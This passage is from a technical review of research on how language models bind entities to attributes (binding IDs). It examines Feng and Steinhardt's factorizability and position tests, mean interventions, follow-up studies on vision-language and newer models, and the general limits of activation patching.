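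The alternative is to intervene again and give both countries the same apparent position. RoPE then rotates their keys by the same angle, so any difference in the attention they receive must come from the activations. This removes the positional cue more directly than the exchange does, and is in some respects a better test. Feng and Steinhardt describe the intervention as a way to limit the bias but give no separate results for it.

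Setting the positions equal assumes that the model can handle two stacks at the same position. It also removes only the positional information that RoPE supplies when the question's tokens attend to the context, so any positional information inside the two stacks remains.

### The activations may already contain position

The most serious limitation is that the model computed every stack before the experimenter moved it. "Thailand" was the second country when its stack was computed, so the stack could encode that one country had already appeared, whereas the token "France" could not attend to any other country. If the stacks do contain this difference, it remains no matter how the experimenter changes their apparent positions.

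The residual stream can carry position information even though RoPE is not applied to it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that causal masking, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, is enough to let a transformer store position information without any position encoding. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see gives the first token 1/27 of its weight at "France", the 27th token, and 1/36 at "Thailand", the 36th. The amount that each country's stack receives from the first token then indicates how far into the text the country is.

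Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that use RoPE. They predicted each head's attention from the distance between tokens, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the tokens' actual positions. All three families had heads where it improved significantly. When they removed the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, between 9% and 35% of the average effect remained. They attribute this remainder to position information in the residual stream.

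The effect was strongest at the start of a text. In Llama-3.2-3B, actual position explained an extra 30% of the variation in attention for the first five tokens, about 3% for tokens 12 to 24 and under 2% for tokens 25 to 49. In the CAPITALS prompt, the names and countries follow an instruction, so they fall roughly in the last two ranges. The stacks therefore probably carry a weak trace of token position. Ruscio and colleagues did not measure whether such traces affect a model's answers, and they tested models newer than LLaMA-30b.

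A record of order is the bigger concern, because the model would need to encode only that "Thailand" is the second country, not that it is token 36. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* reports that changing such a record changes which attribute a model retrieves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that activations for the first and last groups in a list are easy to tell apart, while those for the middle groups overlap. Two-pair texts may even be the easiest case for a mechanism based on order, because they contain only a first and a last pair.

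The position test is therefore evidence against the model working out an order from apparent positions when the question arrives, but the model could still have written an order into the stacks while reading.

### The altered texts are unnatural

After the names trade places, Alice's stack of activations is where Bob's name was, but the words of her sentence have not moved. Normal text never produces this arrangement, so a model's behaviour here might not reflect how it handles ordinary text.

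Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. One example is their replication of Feng and Steinhardt's mean intervention, which adds an average difference between slots to the activations. They also explain how two natural states can combine into an unnatural one. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

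The position test similarly combines a natural stack with a natural position that does not belong to it. It is a milder intervention than adding a vector to the context's residual stream vectors, because it leaves them exactly as the model computed them. The mismatch between stack and position changes the attention scores, which then affect the activations at the question's tokens.

Grant and colleagues regard a departure as harmless if it does not affect the later computation that a claim is about. It becomes a problem if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, since these pathways could even produce the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In the position test, a model that normally uses distance might switch to tags if the altered positions are unusable. The unchanged answers would then show that tags are sufficient, but would provide little evidence about which cue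 the model normally uses.

The gradual procedure partly protects against this. Moving two names one token closer together is a much smaller disturbance than exchanging them, and if the model switched from distance to a backup cue, the curve should change somewhere between its two ends. The reported results show almost no change for names and a gradual trend for countries, which makes a hidden switch less plausible, although one that kept the probabilities nearly constant would be hard to see. Grant and colleagues say that a departure does not make a method invalid or its conclusions wrong.

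### Reading a pairing and writing it

Feng and Steinhardt move the context's frozen activations after the model has already connected Alice with France, so the test can't show how the model made that connection.

Word order must play some part in creating the binding. "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand" contain the same words as a text with the two countries swapped, so only the arrangement shows who lives where. The model may use distance, grammar or the order of the items to assign matching tags, then look the tags up without using token position, which would be consistent with the result.

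Position could contribute at the writing stage through attention heads that attend to the previous token, like those Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B. Such a head could copy binding information from each name to the word "lives" after it, and it would find the name by token position alone. Feng and Steinhardt's intervention would not disturb this copying, because it moves the activations after the copying is done. Testing this stage would require changing the positions while the model is still processing the context and letting it recompute all the later activations.

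## Where the two properties hold and where they fail

CAPITALS uses a single template, so a model might pair names with countries by a shortcut that works only for sentences of that form. Feng and Steinhardt therefore repeated their experiments on other tasks, four with LLaMA-30b and a harder one with LLaMA-65b. These models date from 2023, as do the Pythia and Tulu models discussed below, so the results may not carry over to current models.

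### The other tasks

| Task | Example text | Difference from CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| PARALLEL | "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." | Both people come before both countries |
| SHAPES | "The square is red. The circle is blue." | The question names a colour and the answer is a shape |
| FRUITS | "Alice likes eating the apple. Bob likes eating the rice." | The answer is a word from the text |
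| BIOS | "About Alice:" and a short biography | The attribute is about a sentence long |
| ONEHOP | Same as CAPITALS | The question needs a further inference |

In CAPITALS, each person shares a sentence with the right country, so a model could pair whatever appears in the same sentence. PARALLEL removes this cue by putting all four items in one sentence. A model that picked the next country after each name would also fail, because France is the next country after both Alice and Bob. But if every word is one token, France comes nine tokens after Alice and Thailand nine tokens after Bob, so a model could still answer correctly by using a fixed distance, which only the position test can rule out.

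SHAPES reverses the grammar by making the entity an adjective and the attribute a noun. The attribute also comes first, so direct binding would have to store the shape in the colour's activations, the reverse of CAPITALS. If the model did this, replacing the shape's stack would not change the answer. A successful attribute swap in SHAPES is therefore evidence against this reversed form of direct binding.

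FRUITS drops the step from country to capital, so the model can copy its answer from the text. (The template also has a stray "respectively" at the end of the second sentence.)

Feng and Steinhardt report only one failure on the two tests among these four tasks, the attribute swap in BIOS. However, they tested position less thoroughly outside CAPITALS, moving the activations only to places near their original positions and near the fully exchanged ones. They therefore have no results for the positions in between, where a switch from one cue to another might show up.

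Both properties also held for LLaMA-65b on ONEHOP, a task that requires further reasoning from a pairing. For example, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, gives colours for three other cities, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan.

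Feng and Steinhardt also used mean interventions on ONEHOP to exchange the two slots' tags while leaving the items alone. Without intervention, the model correctly answered 73% of questions about the first person and 79% of those about the second. Exchanging the tags of either the people or the countries reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%. Completely reversing the pairing would give 27% and 21%, so the exchange came close to a full reversal, and the model carried the altered pairing through the later steps of inference.

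Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether different tasks share their tags. They took CAPITALS texts with three pairs and subtracted the average differences between slots, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added differences estimated on CAPITALS or another task. Accuracy was 88% with differences from CAPITALS itself, 87% with those from PARALLEL, 80% with FRUITS, 71% with SHAPES and 47% with BIOS, compared with 31% with random vectors. The model evidently marks slots in much the same way in PARALLEL as in CAPITALS, despite the different sentence structure. But every task lists its pairs in order, so the shared element could still be an order index.

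### Why attribute swaps fail in BIOS

Each BIOS text pairs two names with two biographies, and the model has to infer a person's occupation. The entity swap works because the model links Alice's biography to a new name put in her slot. The attribute swap fails because it replaces the activations at only one token.

Suppose Alice's biography reads "She reports on local politics for a daily newspaper" and the one in the source text reads "She treats patients at a rural clinic". Replacing the first token exchanges one "She" for another. The activations at "reports" and "newspaper" do not change, so the model can still infer that Alice is a journalist.

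This failure is not evidence that biographies lack tags, but BIOS also provides no evidence that attributes of this length are factorizable. A proper test would replace the whole biography, which Feng and Steinhardt do not report doing. This would be awkward because two biographies rarely have the same number of tokens.

### A multiple-choice task that breaks factorizability

The multiple-choice task is a more serious exception. The model classifies a film review as positive or negative and answers with a letter. The list of options comes before the review, so the model must store which letter goes with which option before the review determines which letter is needed. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this unusual order, but Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, could.

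Feng and Steinhardt used two contexts that differ only in their letters:

| Context | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Target | C: Negative | A: Positive |
| Source | A: Negative | C: Positive |

They copied activations from the source into the target, starting at the end of each line and including more tokens each time, and measured how often the model answered according to the source. It almost never did when nothing was copied, and almost always did when the entire lines were. Surprisingly, copying only the activations at "ative", the end of "Negative", and at the whitespace after it was enough to change the pairing almost completely.

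The text at those tokens is identical in the two contexts, so the activations can differ only because a different letter came earlier. Under the binding ID hypothesis, the copying should have had no effect, because "Negative" is the option in slot 0 both times and should have the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that Tulu-13b binds directly, by storing the letter in the option's activations.

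This is in effect the control that the CAPITALS experiment lacked. It kept the same item in the same slot but gave it a different partner, and the swap changed nearly everything.

The result does not fully determine how the letter is stored. A tag based on the letters themselves, such as "earlier in the alphabet", would also move with the option's activations. Factorizability would fail either way, because such a tag would still depend on content.

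It is also hard to say why this task differs, because the model, its training and the kind of swap all changed together. Direct binding might come from the multiple-choice format, from instruction tuning, or from something that the CAPITALS swaps would have failed to detect in LLaMA-30b too.

### Model size and training data

The evidence on model size comes from mean interventions, not the two swap tests. Feng and Steinhardt used CAPITALS texts with three pairs and moved each person's tag along by one. If the pairs are Alice–France, Bob–Thailand and Carol–Italy, a model that matches tags should now answer Bangkok for Alice, Rome for Bob and Paris for Carol. The intervention worked better in larger models in both the Pythia and LLaMA families, though Feng and Steinhardt left out LLaMA-65b because of the compute it required. They conclude that every sufficiently large model in the two families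 uses binding IDs, and that larger models may have more structured representations.

The trend does not show that factorizability or position independence improves with size, because Feng and Steinhardt report no swap results for the smaller models. A small model may also fail a swap test because it is inaccurate even without a swap. If it picks the right capital only half the time, even a perfect exchange of tags would probably produce the shifted answer no more than about half the time.

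Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data instead. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next token is "tall". The actual training sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so the model could not learn which attribute usually goes with which entity.

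The test for tags changed the activation at the last token, which names the person the question was about. It subtracted the average activation for questions about the first entity and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the other entity's attribute.

When any token could be an entity or an attribute, the flip rate was 100%. It fell as more tokens appeared in only one role during training, reaching 44% when all of them did. Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time in these experiments, so unfamiliar inputs, rather than missing tags, may explain some of the drop.

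A vocabulary of five tokens gave a flip rate of 23%, while larger vocabularies gave rates at or near 100%. Five tokens allow at most 800 different sequences, few enough for a model to memorise. The tag estimates are also rougher with five tokens, because Li and Webb computed them from half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

A network without attention, which processes the whole sequence as one long vector, also reached 100%, so a tag-like signal can develop without attention. The factorizability test cannot be run on this network because it has no separate stack of activations for each token. The position test would not work on Li and Webb's transformers because these add position vectors to the embeddings instead of using RoPE. Li and Webb's exchange shows that the model uses a tag when it looks up an answer, but it does not test whether the activations at each entity and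 attribute can be replaced separately.

Their results also suggest that larger models are not always more structured. On a different task, completing patterns such as ABA, they compared a two-layer and a twelve-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50. When each model had just learned the task, the flip rate was 96% in the small one and 0% in the large one. The large model developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training.

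Neither study tests whether the low rate for five tokens is connected to the multiple-choice exception, which involves five letters and two options. The connection is uncertain because Tulu-13b's training covered far more than this task.

### Repetitions on vision-language models

Few researchers have repeated the two tests. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) is the clearest repetition, and it uses LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes both images and text. In the paper's example, the image shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. To answer what the sphere contains, the model has to connect the sphere with "green" using the image, and "green" with P using the text.

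A second image and text, with a yellow cone and items B and R, supply the replacement activations. These are the mean log probabilities for swaps in the first slot, labelled with the letters of the example:

| Replacement | Question about | P | I | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | sphere | −9.29 | −13.59 | −15.29 | −15.31 |
| B for P | sphere | −12.77 | −13.23 | −9.30 | −15.18 |
| Cone for sphere | sphere | −10.99 | −11.27 | −14.02 | −14.04 |
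| Cone for sphere | cone | −9.41 | −13.23 | −14.96 | −15.09 |
| Yellow for green | sphere | −9.28 | −13.59 | −15.18 | −15.22 |

The item swap meets the strict definition of factorizability very well in one respect, because B is as probable after the swap as P was before it. When the cone replaces the sphere, the model binds the cone to item P, and it gives items P and I nearly equal scores when asked about the missing sphere.

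The old item still affects the model's output after it is replaced. Once B replaces P, neither P nor R is a correct answer to any question, yet P scores 2.41 higher than R, which makes it about 11 times as probable. Most of this gap seems to be a general preference for a letter that was in the original text, because P also scores 1.87 higher than R when the question is about the cube.

All of these probabilities are tiny. A log probability of −9.29 is about one in 11,000, so the model puts nearly all its probability on tokens outside the four candidates. Saravanan and colleagues do not explain this. It may result from how they scored the items, which span two tokens each. The ranking of the candidates is still informative, but by this measure the model would hardly ever give any of them as an answer.

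Replacing the colour had no effect, but this is weak evidence for tags. Saravanan and colleagues expected the result because both colours in the first slot should have the same tag, but it fits equally well with a model that has finished using the colour by the time the question arrives. When they exchanged the colour tags between slots, accuracy stayed at 100%, whereas exchanging the tags of the objects or the items cut it to 5% or less.

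In the position test, the model kept choosing the right item while the apparent positions of the objects, items or colours moved past each other. This is weaker evidence for images than for text, because the vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens, may already have put the layout into the activations.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that this layout information matters a great deal when models answer questions about the arrangement of three objects. In the five models they studied, order information came mainly from the vision encoder and extended into the background. Simple classifiers trained to read an object's place from its own tokens could also read it from nearby background tokens.

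This is a problem for factorizability, which requires the relevant information to be in the item's own activations. It may also help explain why Saravanan and colleagues got the best results in the earlier experiment when they replaced more than the 5 × 5 tokens each object covered. They also replaced three tokens on every side, for a total of 121 tokens instead of 25, in both image crops that contained the object.

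Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, provide evidence for local storage. They swapped the tags of two objects only in the image tokens that the objects cover, and this was highly effective at making models report the other object's colour. However, they added the difference between tags at double strength, so the experiment shows that local tags can determine the answer but doesn't rule out influence from the background. The tags are independent of content, as binding IDs should be, but they represent places in the image and so are not independent of position.

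In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in log probability between the right item and the other one, without replacing any activations. They call this difference the "Factorization Margin", but it is not the factorizability test. It fell from 5.45 when the text and question were both in English to 2.80 for a Mandarin text with an Arabic question, while accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 90%. In a separate experiment, they swapped the two objects' activations one layer at a time, and the effect was weaker when the languages differed. A swap that succeeds in English might therefore be less clean when languages are mixed, although none of these studies ran the factorizability test on mixed languages.

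### Newer language models

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a repetition of both tests on text-only models newer than the 2023 ones. Later studies use other interventions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by replacing activations at the last token, and they note that Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) applies the same approach to newer families, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4.

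*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports interventions on binding IDs in the attention heads of Gemma and Llama models, with results closer to the original hypothesis. Both families showed a binding ID mechanism, though query-key matching was clearer in Gemma and Llama relied more on the keys. Some newer models therefore probably use tags, but these results don't establish whether replacing an item's whole stack would change only that item.

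The position test would also need some adaptation for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, which is inconvenient but feasible. These models combine two RoPE settings, so an experimenter would have to apply the right rotation in each kind of layer. Most of their layers attend only to a window of 512 or 1,024 tokens, but a two-pair text fits easily inside it.

None of the 2023 tasks includes the harder case of an attribute with two owners. Bogdan and Lindsey consider texts in which Alice prepares a food and Bob consumes it. They found that open-source models struggle to encode both relationships on one token, whereas frontier models can handle such texts. They suggest that frontier models may spread the relationships over neighbouring tokens, with Alice's link at "food" and Bob's at the full stop. If so, replacing the activations at "food" would change what Alice prepares but might not change what Bob eats,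 much as replacing one token of a biography leaves the old occupation in place.

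## Do the two properties imply binding IDs?

The two tests check predictions of the binding ID hypothesis, but other hypotheses could make the same predictions. Feng and Steinhardt therefore argue in an appendix that any model with both properties must use binding IDs. They call the argument informal and work it out for two entity–attribute pairs.

### The argument for two pairs

The argument has three premises:

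1. If the stack of activations at one entity or attribute is replaced with the stack from the same slot of any other text, the model answers as if only that item had changed. This is factorizability.
2. Several such replacements work together, so the model answers as if the text had contained all the new items.
3. If the two entities' stacks trade places, or the two attributes' stacks do, the answers stay the same. This is position independence.

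Factorizability yields the functions Γ_E and Γ_A, because the stack at "Italy" from any text with Italy in slot 0 can serve as Γ_A(Italy,0).

The conclusion concerns contexts where the slot labels no longer match the order of the items. Let π_E and π_A be permutations of {0, 1}, each of which either keeps the two labels or exchanges them. The altered context contains, in this order,

Γ_E(e₀, π_E(0)), Γ_A(a₀, π_A(0)), Γ_E(e₁, π_E(1)), Γ_A(a₁, π_A(1)).

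Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model pairs e₀ with a₀ and e₁ with a₁ if π_E = π_A, and pairs e₀ with a₁ and e₁ with a₀ otherwise. In both cases, it retrieves the country whose label matches the name's, wherever their stacks are.

For example, let the order be Alice, France, Bob, Thailand. The names keep their labels, but France has label 1 and Thailand has label 0. The model should answer Bangkok for Alice, even though France comes directly after her in the list. The derivation can start from any text, such as the one about Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan:

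| Place in the text | Original stacks | After four replacements | After the countries trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Γ_E(Carol,0) | Γ_E(Alice,0) | Γ_E(Alice,0) |
| First country | Γ_A(Italy,0) | Γ_A(Thailand,0) | Γ_A(France,1) |
| Second name | Γ_E(Dan,1) | Γ_E(Bob,1) | Γ_E(Bob,1) |
| Second country | Γ_A(Japan,1) | Γ_A(France,1) | Γ_A(Thailand,0) |
| Answer for Alice | no match | Bangkok | Bangkok |

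Each replacement stack comes from the same slot in another text, so the model should answer as if the text had put Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Position independence then implies that swapping the positions leaves these answers unchanged.

This example relies mainly on position independence. An experimenter could start with a real text that puts Alice in Thailand and Bob in France, exchange the countries' stacks, and reach the same arrangement without any replacements. Factorizability adds that the four stacks can come from four different texts, so the match can't depend on anything that only items from the same text share.

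### Do single swaps combine?

The derivation replaces four stacks at once, but the factorizability test replaced only one or two. Feng and Steinhardt include the missing step in their definition, where they write that the substitutions "should also compose appropriately".

The success of single swaps does not imply that a second swap will also work. After "Italy" replaces "France", the model may answer as it would for a text about Italy, but its activations are not those of such a text, because the later tokens still come from the run with France. Factorizability is defined for replacements in the activations of a real text, so it doesn't cover a second replacement in activations that an experimenter has already altered.

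Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching several components together equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. In one example, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Patching the 26 attention heads known to perform the task lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Patching all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 heads together lowered it by 3.68, less than the 6.19 obtained by adding the two effects.

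Binding IDs themselves predict a large interaction, however, so finding one does not refute the premise. When the question is about Carol, the probability of Rome should stay low if only Italy or only Carol is swapped into Alice's text, but it should be high if both are. The two single effects are then near zero and the joint effect is large. The premise requires only that the joint swap produce the answers of the jointly edited text.

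Feng and Steinhardt tested one such case. They put Carol and Italy into the same slot together, and the model answered Rome. This is the easiest joint swap, because both stacks came from the same text, where they were already a pair. A harder test would take Carol from one text and Italy from another, or replace items in both slots.

### From a sample to every text

Factorizability is a claim about any two contexts in the task, but the evidence is an average over 100 sampled contexts. If the swap failed in 3% of contexts, a sample of 100 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

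Small failure rates also add up over the steps of the derivation. If each of the four replacements and the exchange of places works 97% of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only 86% of the time. The argument may therefore support a conclusion about most texts, but not the exact statement that Feng and Steinhardt derive.

Failures matter more if they cluster in one kind of text. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to retrieve an item from a list of groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". The researchers tested whether a single variable, the position of the group in question, determines the answer. This account predicted the model's behaviour very well for groups at either end of the list but much less well for those in the middle. An average over all groups would have hidden this difference.

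### From two pairs to longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt fix the number of pairs at two "for simplicity", but the hypothesis is about n pairs. Part of the generalisation is easy, because any reordering of a list can be built by swapping two items at a time. Position independence for two items therefore extends to n if every swap works regardless of the earlier ones, which is again an assumption about combining interventions.

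The harder problem is that with two pairs, a tag only needs to carry a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether another country came earlier. With seven pairs, the model needs seven distinguishable tags, and there are 5,040 ways to match the entities with the attributes.

Three pairs allow a sharper test than two. When Feng and Steinhardt shifted each person's tag by one, Alice received tag 1 and should have matched Thailand, the second country. Shifting the countries' tags instead gives Italy, the third country, tag 0, so Italy should match Alice. Matching by tag therefore predicts that the two interventions shift the answers in opposite directions, whereas with two pairs it predicts the same reversal for both. In the larger models, the answers mostly followed the three-pair predictions.

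The evidence is weaker for longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that two studies with seven pairs found a mechanism based on list position, but that this mechanism alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

### Are token positions the same as slots?

The derivation allows stacks to be swapped, while the experiment changed the rotations that encode token position. For a frozen context in a model with RoPE, these are the same operation, because the question's tokens have access only to a set of position–stack pairs. If France's stack is at position 27 and Thailand's is at 36, swapping the two positions produces the same set as swapping the two stacks.

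The premise therefore holds for positions in the text. Any record of order inside a stack moves with the stack, so in the derivation it would be part of what the label stands for.

The derivation requires only that the pairing stay the same, so the drift that Feng and Steinhardt saw when they moved the countries does not undermine it.

### What is the tag?

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion gives little information about the tag. The 0 in Γ_A(Italy,0) is only the experimenter's label for the first slot. The proof shows that the model matches items whose stacks come from slots with the same number, but not which feature of the stacks makes them match.

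An order index or a trace of the original token position would fit the conclusion as well as an arbitrary symbol. Feng and Steinhardt's definition of the mechanism describes only how the model responds to replacements, so the argument can't rule out any feature that produces the same responses.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that the item and the tag are separate parts of a stack. A model that used 50 countries and two slots could have 100 unrelated vectors, one for each country–slot combination, and a learned rule for which vectors match which names. This model could pass both tests even though its activations for France and Italy would have no tag in common.

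### Changing the tag and keeping the content

Mean interventions test whether there is such a common part. They are also a more direct test of tags because they change the hypothesised tag and keep the item, whereas the factorizability test swaps only items from the same slot. Feng and Steinhardt begin with the assumption that a stack is a sum of content and tag:

Γ_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k) and Γ_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k).

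Here f is the vector for the item and b the vector for the tag. They cannot observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but if the sum is correct, the content cancels when they subtract one slot from another:

Δ_A(k) = b_A(k) − b_A(0) = Γ_A(a,k) − Γ_A(a,0).

They estimated Δ_A(1) from 500 samples, by averaging the difference between the stack at the second country in one text and the stack at the first country in another. The countries vary from text to text, so their contributions should roughly cancel in the average. To exchange the tags, they then changed the stacks as follows:

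Z_A0 → Z_A0 + Δ_A(1) and Z_A1 → Z_A1 − Δ_A(1).

Suppose a stack were just two numbers, the first for the country (5 for France, 8 for Thailand) and the second for the tag (1 for slot 0, 3 for slot 1). Over many texts the countries average out, and the mean difference between the slots is (0, 2). Adding this difference to the stack for France in slot 0, (5, 1), gives (5, 3), which is France with the tag of slot 1. In a real model, the content and the tag may be spread over the same dimensions, but the subtraction works the same way.

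The table shows the calibrated accuracy of LLaMA-30b on CAPITALS with two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt scored the answers against the original text, so a complete reversal of the pairing gives an accuracy of zero.

| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
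| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

The values near zero are more informative than a smaller drop would be, because they show that the model almost always chose the other person's capital. If the intervention had only damaged the stacks, the model would have chosen between the two capitals at random and been right about half the time.

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters. This result also somewhat supports the premise about joint swaps, because the exchange changes all four items' stacks at once and the effects combine as predicted.

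The random vectors had the same length as the real differences but random directions, and they had almost no effect. This shows that the model doesn't reverse its answers after just any change of that size. But the control is easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses.

Feng and Steinhardt obtained similar results for texts that bind three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The experimenter gives two and asks for the third. Across all six ways of assigning the roles, swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3%, and swapping both sets restored it to at least 99%.

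A further experiment, on LLaMA-13b, suggests that tags are points in a continuous space rather than a fixed set of symbols. Feng and Steinhardt first removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new vector, built from differences between the slots of three-pair texts. When the two new vectors were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they were far apart, the model could usually tell the pairs apart again, even if the vectors did not correspond to any of the three slots.

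These results are strong evidence for a separable tag, but they don't identify it. Δ_A(1) contains everything that differs on average between first and second countries, including any record of their order. It may also contain differences unrelated to binding. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) suggest that such systematic errors may explain why differences between averages swapped the tags of the second and third items less well than another method did.

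Part of this problem is avoidable. In its pattern-completion task, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* estimates the difference from two sets of texts built from exactly the same tokens, so the content cancels by design instead of on average.

### General limits of activation swaps

Both the swaps and the mean interventions leave the rest of the context frozen, so any effect depends on that context as well as on the new stack.

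Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this dependence an interaction between a component and its bypass, meaning all the routes around it. One can measure it by swapping activations in both directions, putting the new activation in the old run and the old activation in the new run. Without an interaction, both swaps would have the same effect. In GPT-2 small, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads when the texts differed in one word (rank correlation 0.996). When the texts differed more, the correlation fell to about 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

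They also prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three factors: how much the component changes between the texts, how much the bypass changes, and how strongly the later computation curves. The contexts in the factorizability test share a template, but all four items differ, so the bypass could change a lot. It would change less if the source text differed from the target only in having Italy instead of France. But that design would not show whether Italy's stack works without its original partner, so the two designs complement each other.

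Copies of a pairing elsewhere in the model are a related problem, because backup components can take over after an intervention. In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads. A second copy of a pairing could likewise affect the answer more after a swap than in an ordinary run. The roughly uniform answers about Alice make an influential second copy unlikely in CAPITALS, but that evidence comes from only one task and one model.

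Replacing all layers at once creates a different uncertainty, because the question's tokens may use the tag from one layer and the country from another, and the replacement would move both. For instance, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt read names and countries from layer 20 of a 40-layer model and the binding between them from layer 15.

An altered state can also produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with a mean intervention. Four numbers feed three units, and a positive total output means class A. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is zero or less for every natural state of either class, so the unit is normally inactive. Adding the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a natural class B state,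 (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two are inactive. The third unit alone therefore changes the decision to class A, as predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem in real language models by planting hidden pathways in them. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they did not change the models' behaviour, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

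How far an intervention pushes activations from their usual range is a poor guide to whether it worked through the right mechanism. Two standard distance measures never scored above 0.62 at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a pronoun task they scored below 0.5 for every model, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The divergence that Grant and colleagues measured when they replicated the mean intervention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore doesn't reliably show that the result is wrong, nor would a small divergence reliably show that it is right.

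Liu and Chen say it is better to check the later computation. They limit each later unit to the values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside the normal range of individual units. This is somewhat reassuring, since Pythia is one of the two families in which Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs. But the tasks were different, and the check often missed planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one specially restricted intervention depended on unusual later activity.

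The same check would also work for mean interventions on binding. After the intervention swaps the countries' tags, the model answers Bangkok for Alice. It gives the same answer without intervention when the text places Alice in Thailand, so such texts would provide the normal ranges for comparison.

### Reading the pairing from the activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt use propositional probes to read pairings out of unaltered activations, without asking the model a question. Simple classifiers first detect which names, countries, occupations and foods the activations represent. A similarity measure that uses only directions related to binding then assigns each attribute to the name it matches best. The researchers found those directions using interventions, so the method is not fully independent of the earlier methods.

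In Tulu-2-13b, the probes recovered all six facts about two people in 97% of template texts, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. When Feng and colleagues added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the template texts, the model's answers were completely correct for only 7% of them, but the probes were still right for 98%. The correct pairing of people and facts is therefore present in the activations even when the model's answers are wrong.

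The probes have not shown what the tag consists of. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and the directions it uses partly reflect the relative order of the names and attributes.

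## Could the binding ID be an order number?

The simplest thing the tag could be is an order index. On this account, the model numbers the items as it reads and matches the numbers later:

1. It writes "first" into the activations at "Alice" and "second" into those at "Bob".
2. It counts the countries separately, writing "first" at "France" and "second" at "Thailand".
3. When the question names Alice, it looks up her number.
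4. It retrieves the country with the same number.

The model keeps two numbered lists, one of names and one of countries, and matches them by number. This gives the right answer only because the text presents the names and the countries in the same order, since nothing in the activations records that Alice and France belong together.

### Why the two tests cannot rule it out

The factorizability test replaces France with Italy. Each is the first country in its context, so the order number stays the same and the model answers Rome for Alice. If Carol also replaces Alice, Carol and Italy are both numbered first, so the model answers Rome for Carol and has no matching name when asked about Alice.

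In the position test, any order number stored in the activations would have moved with them, so France would still be marked as first in Thailand's position. The mean interventions are also consistent with an order number, because adding the average difference between the slots should change France's number from first to second.

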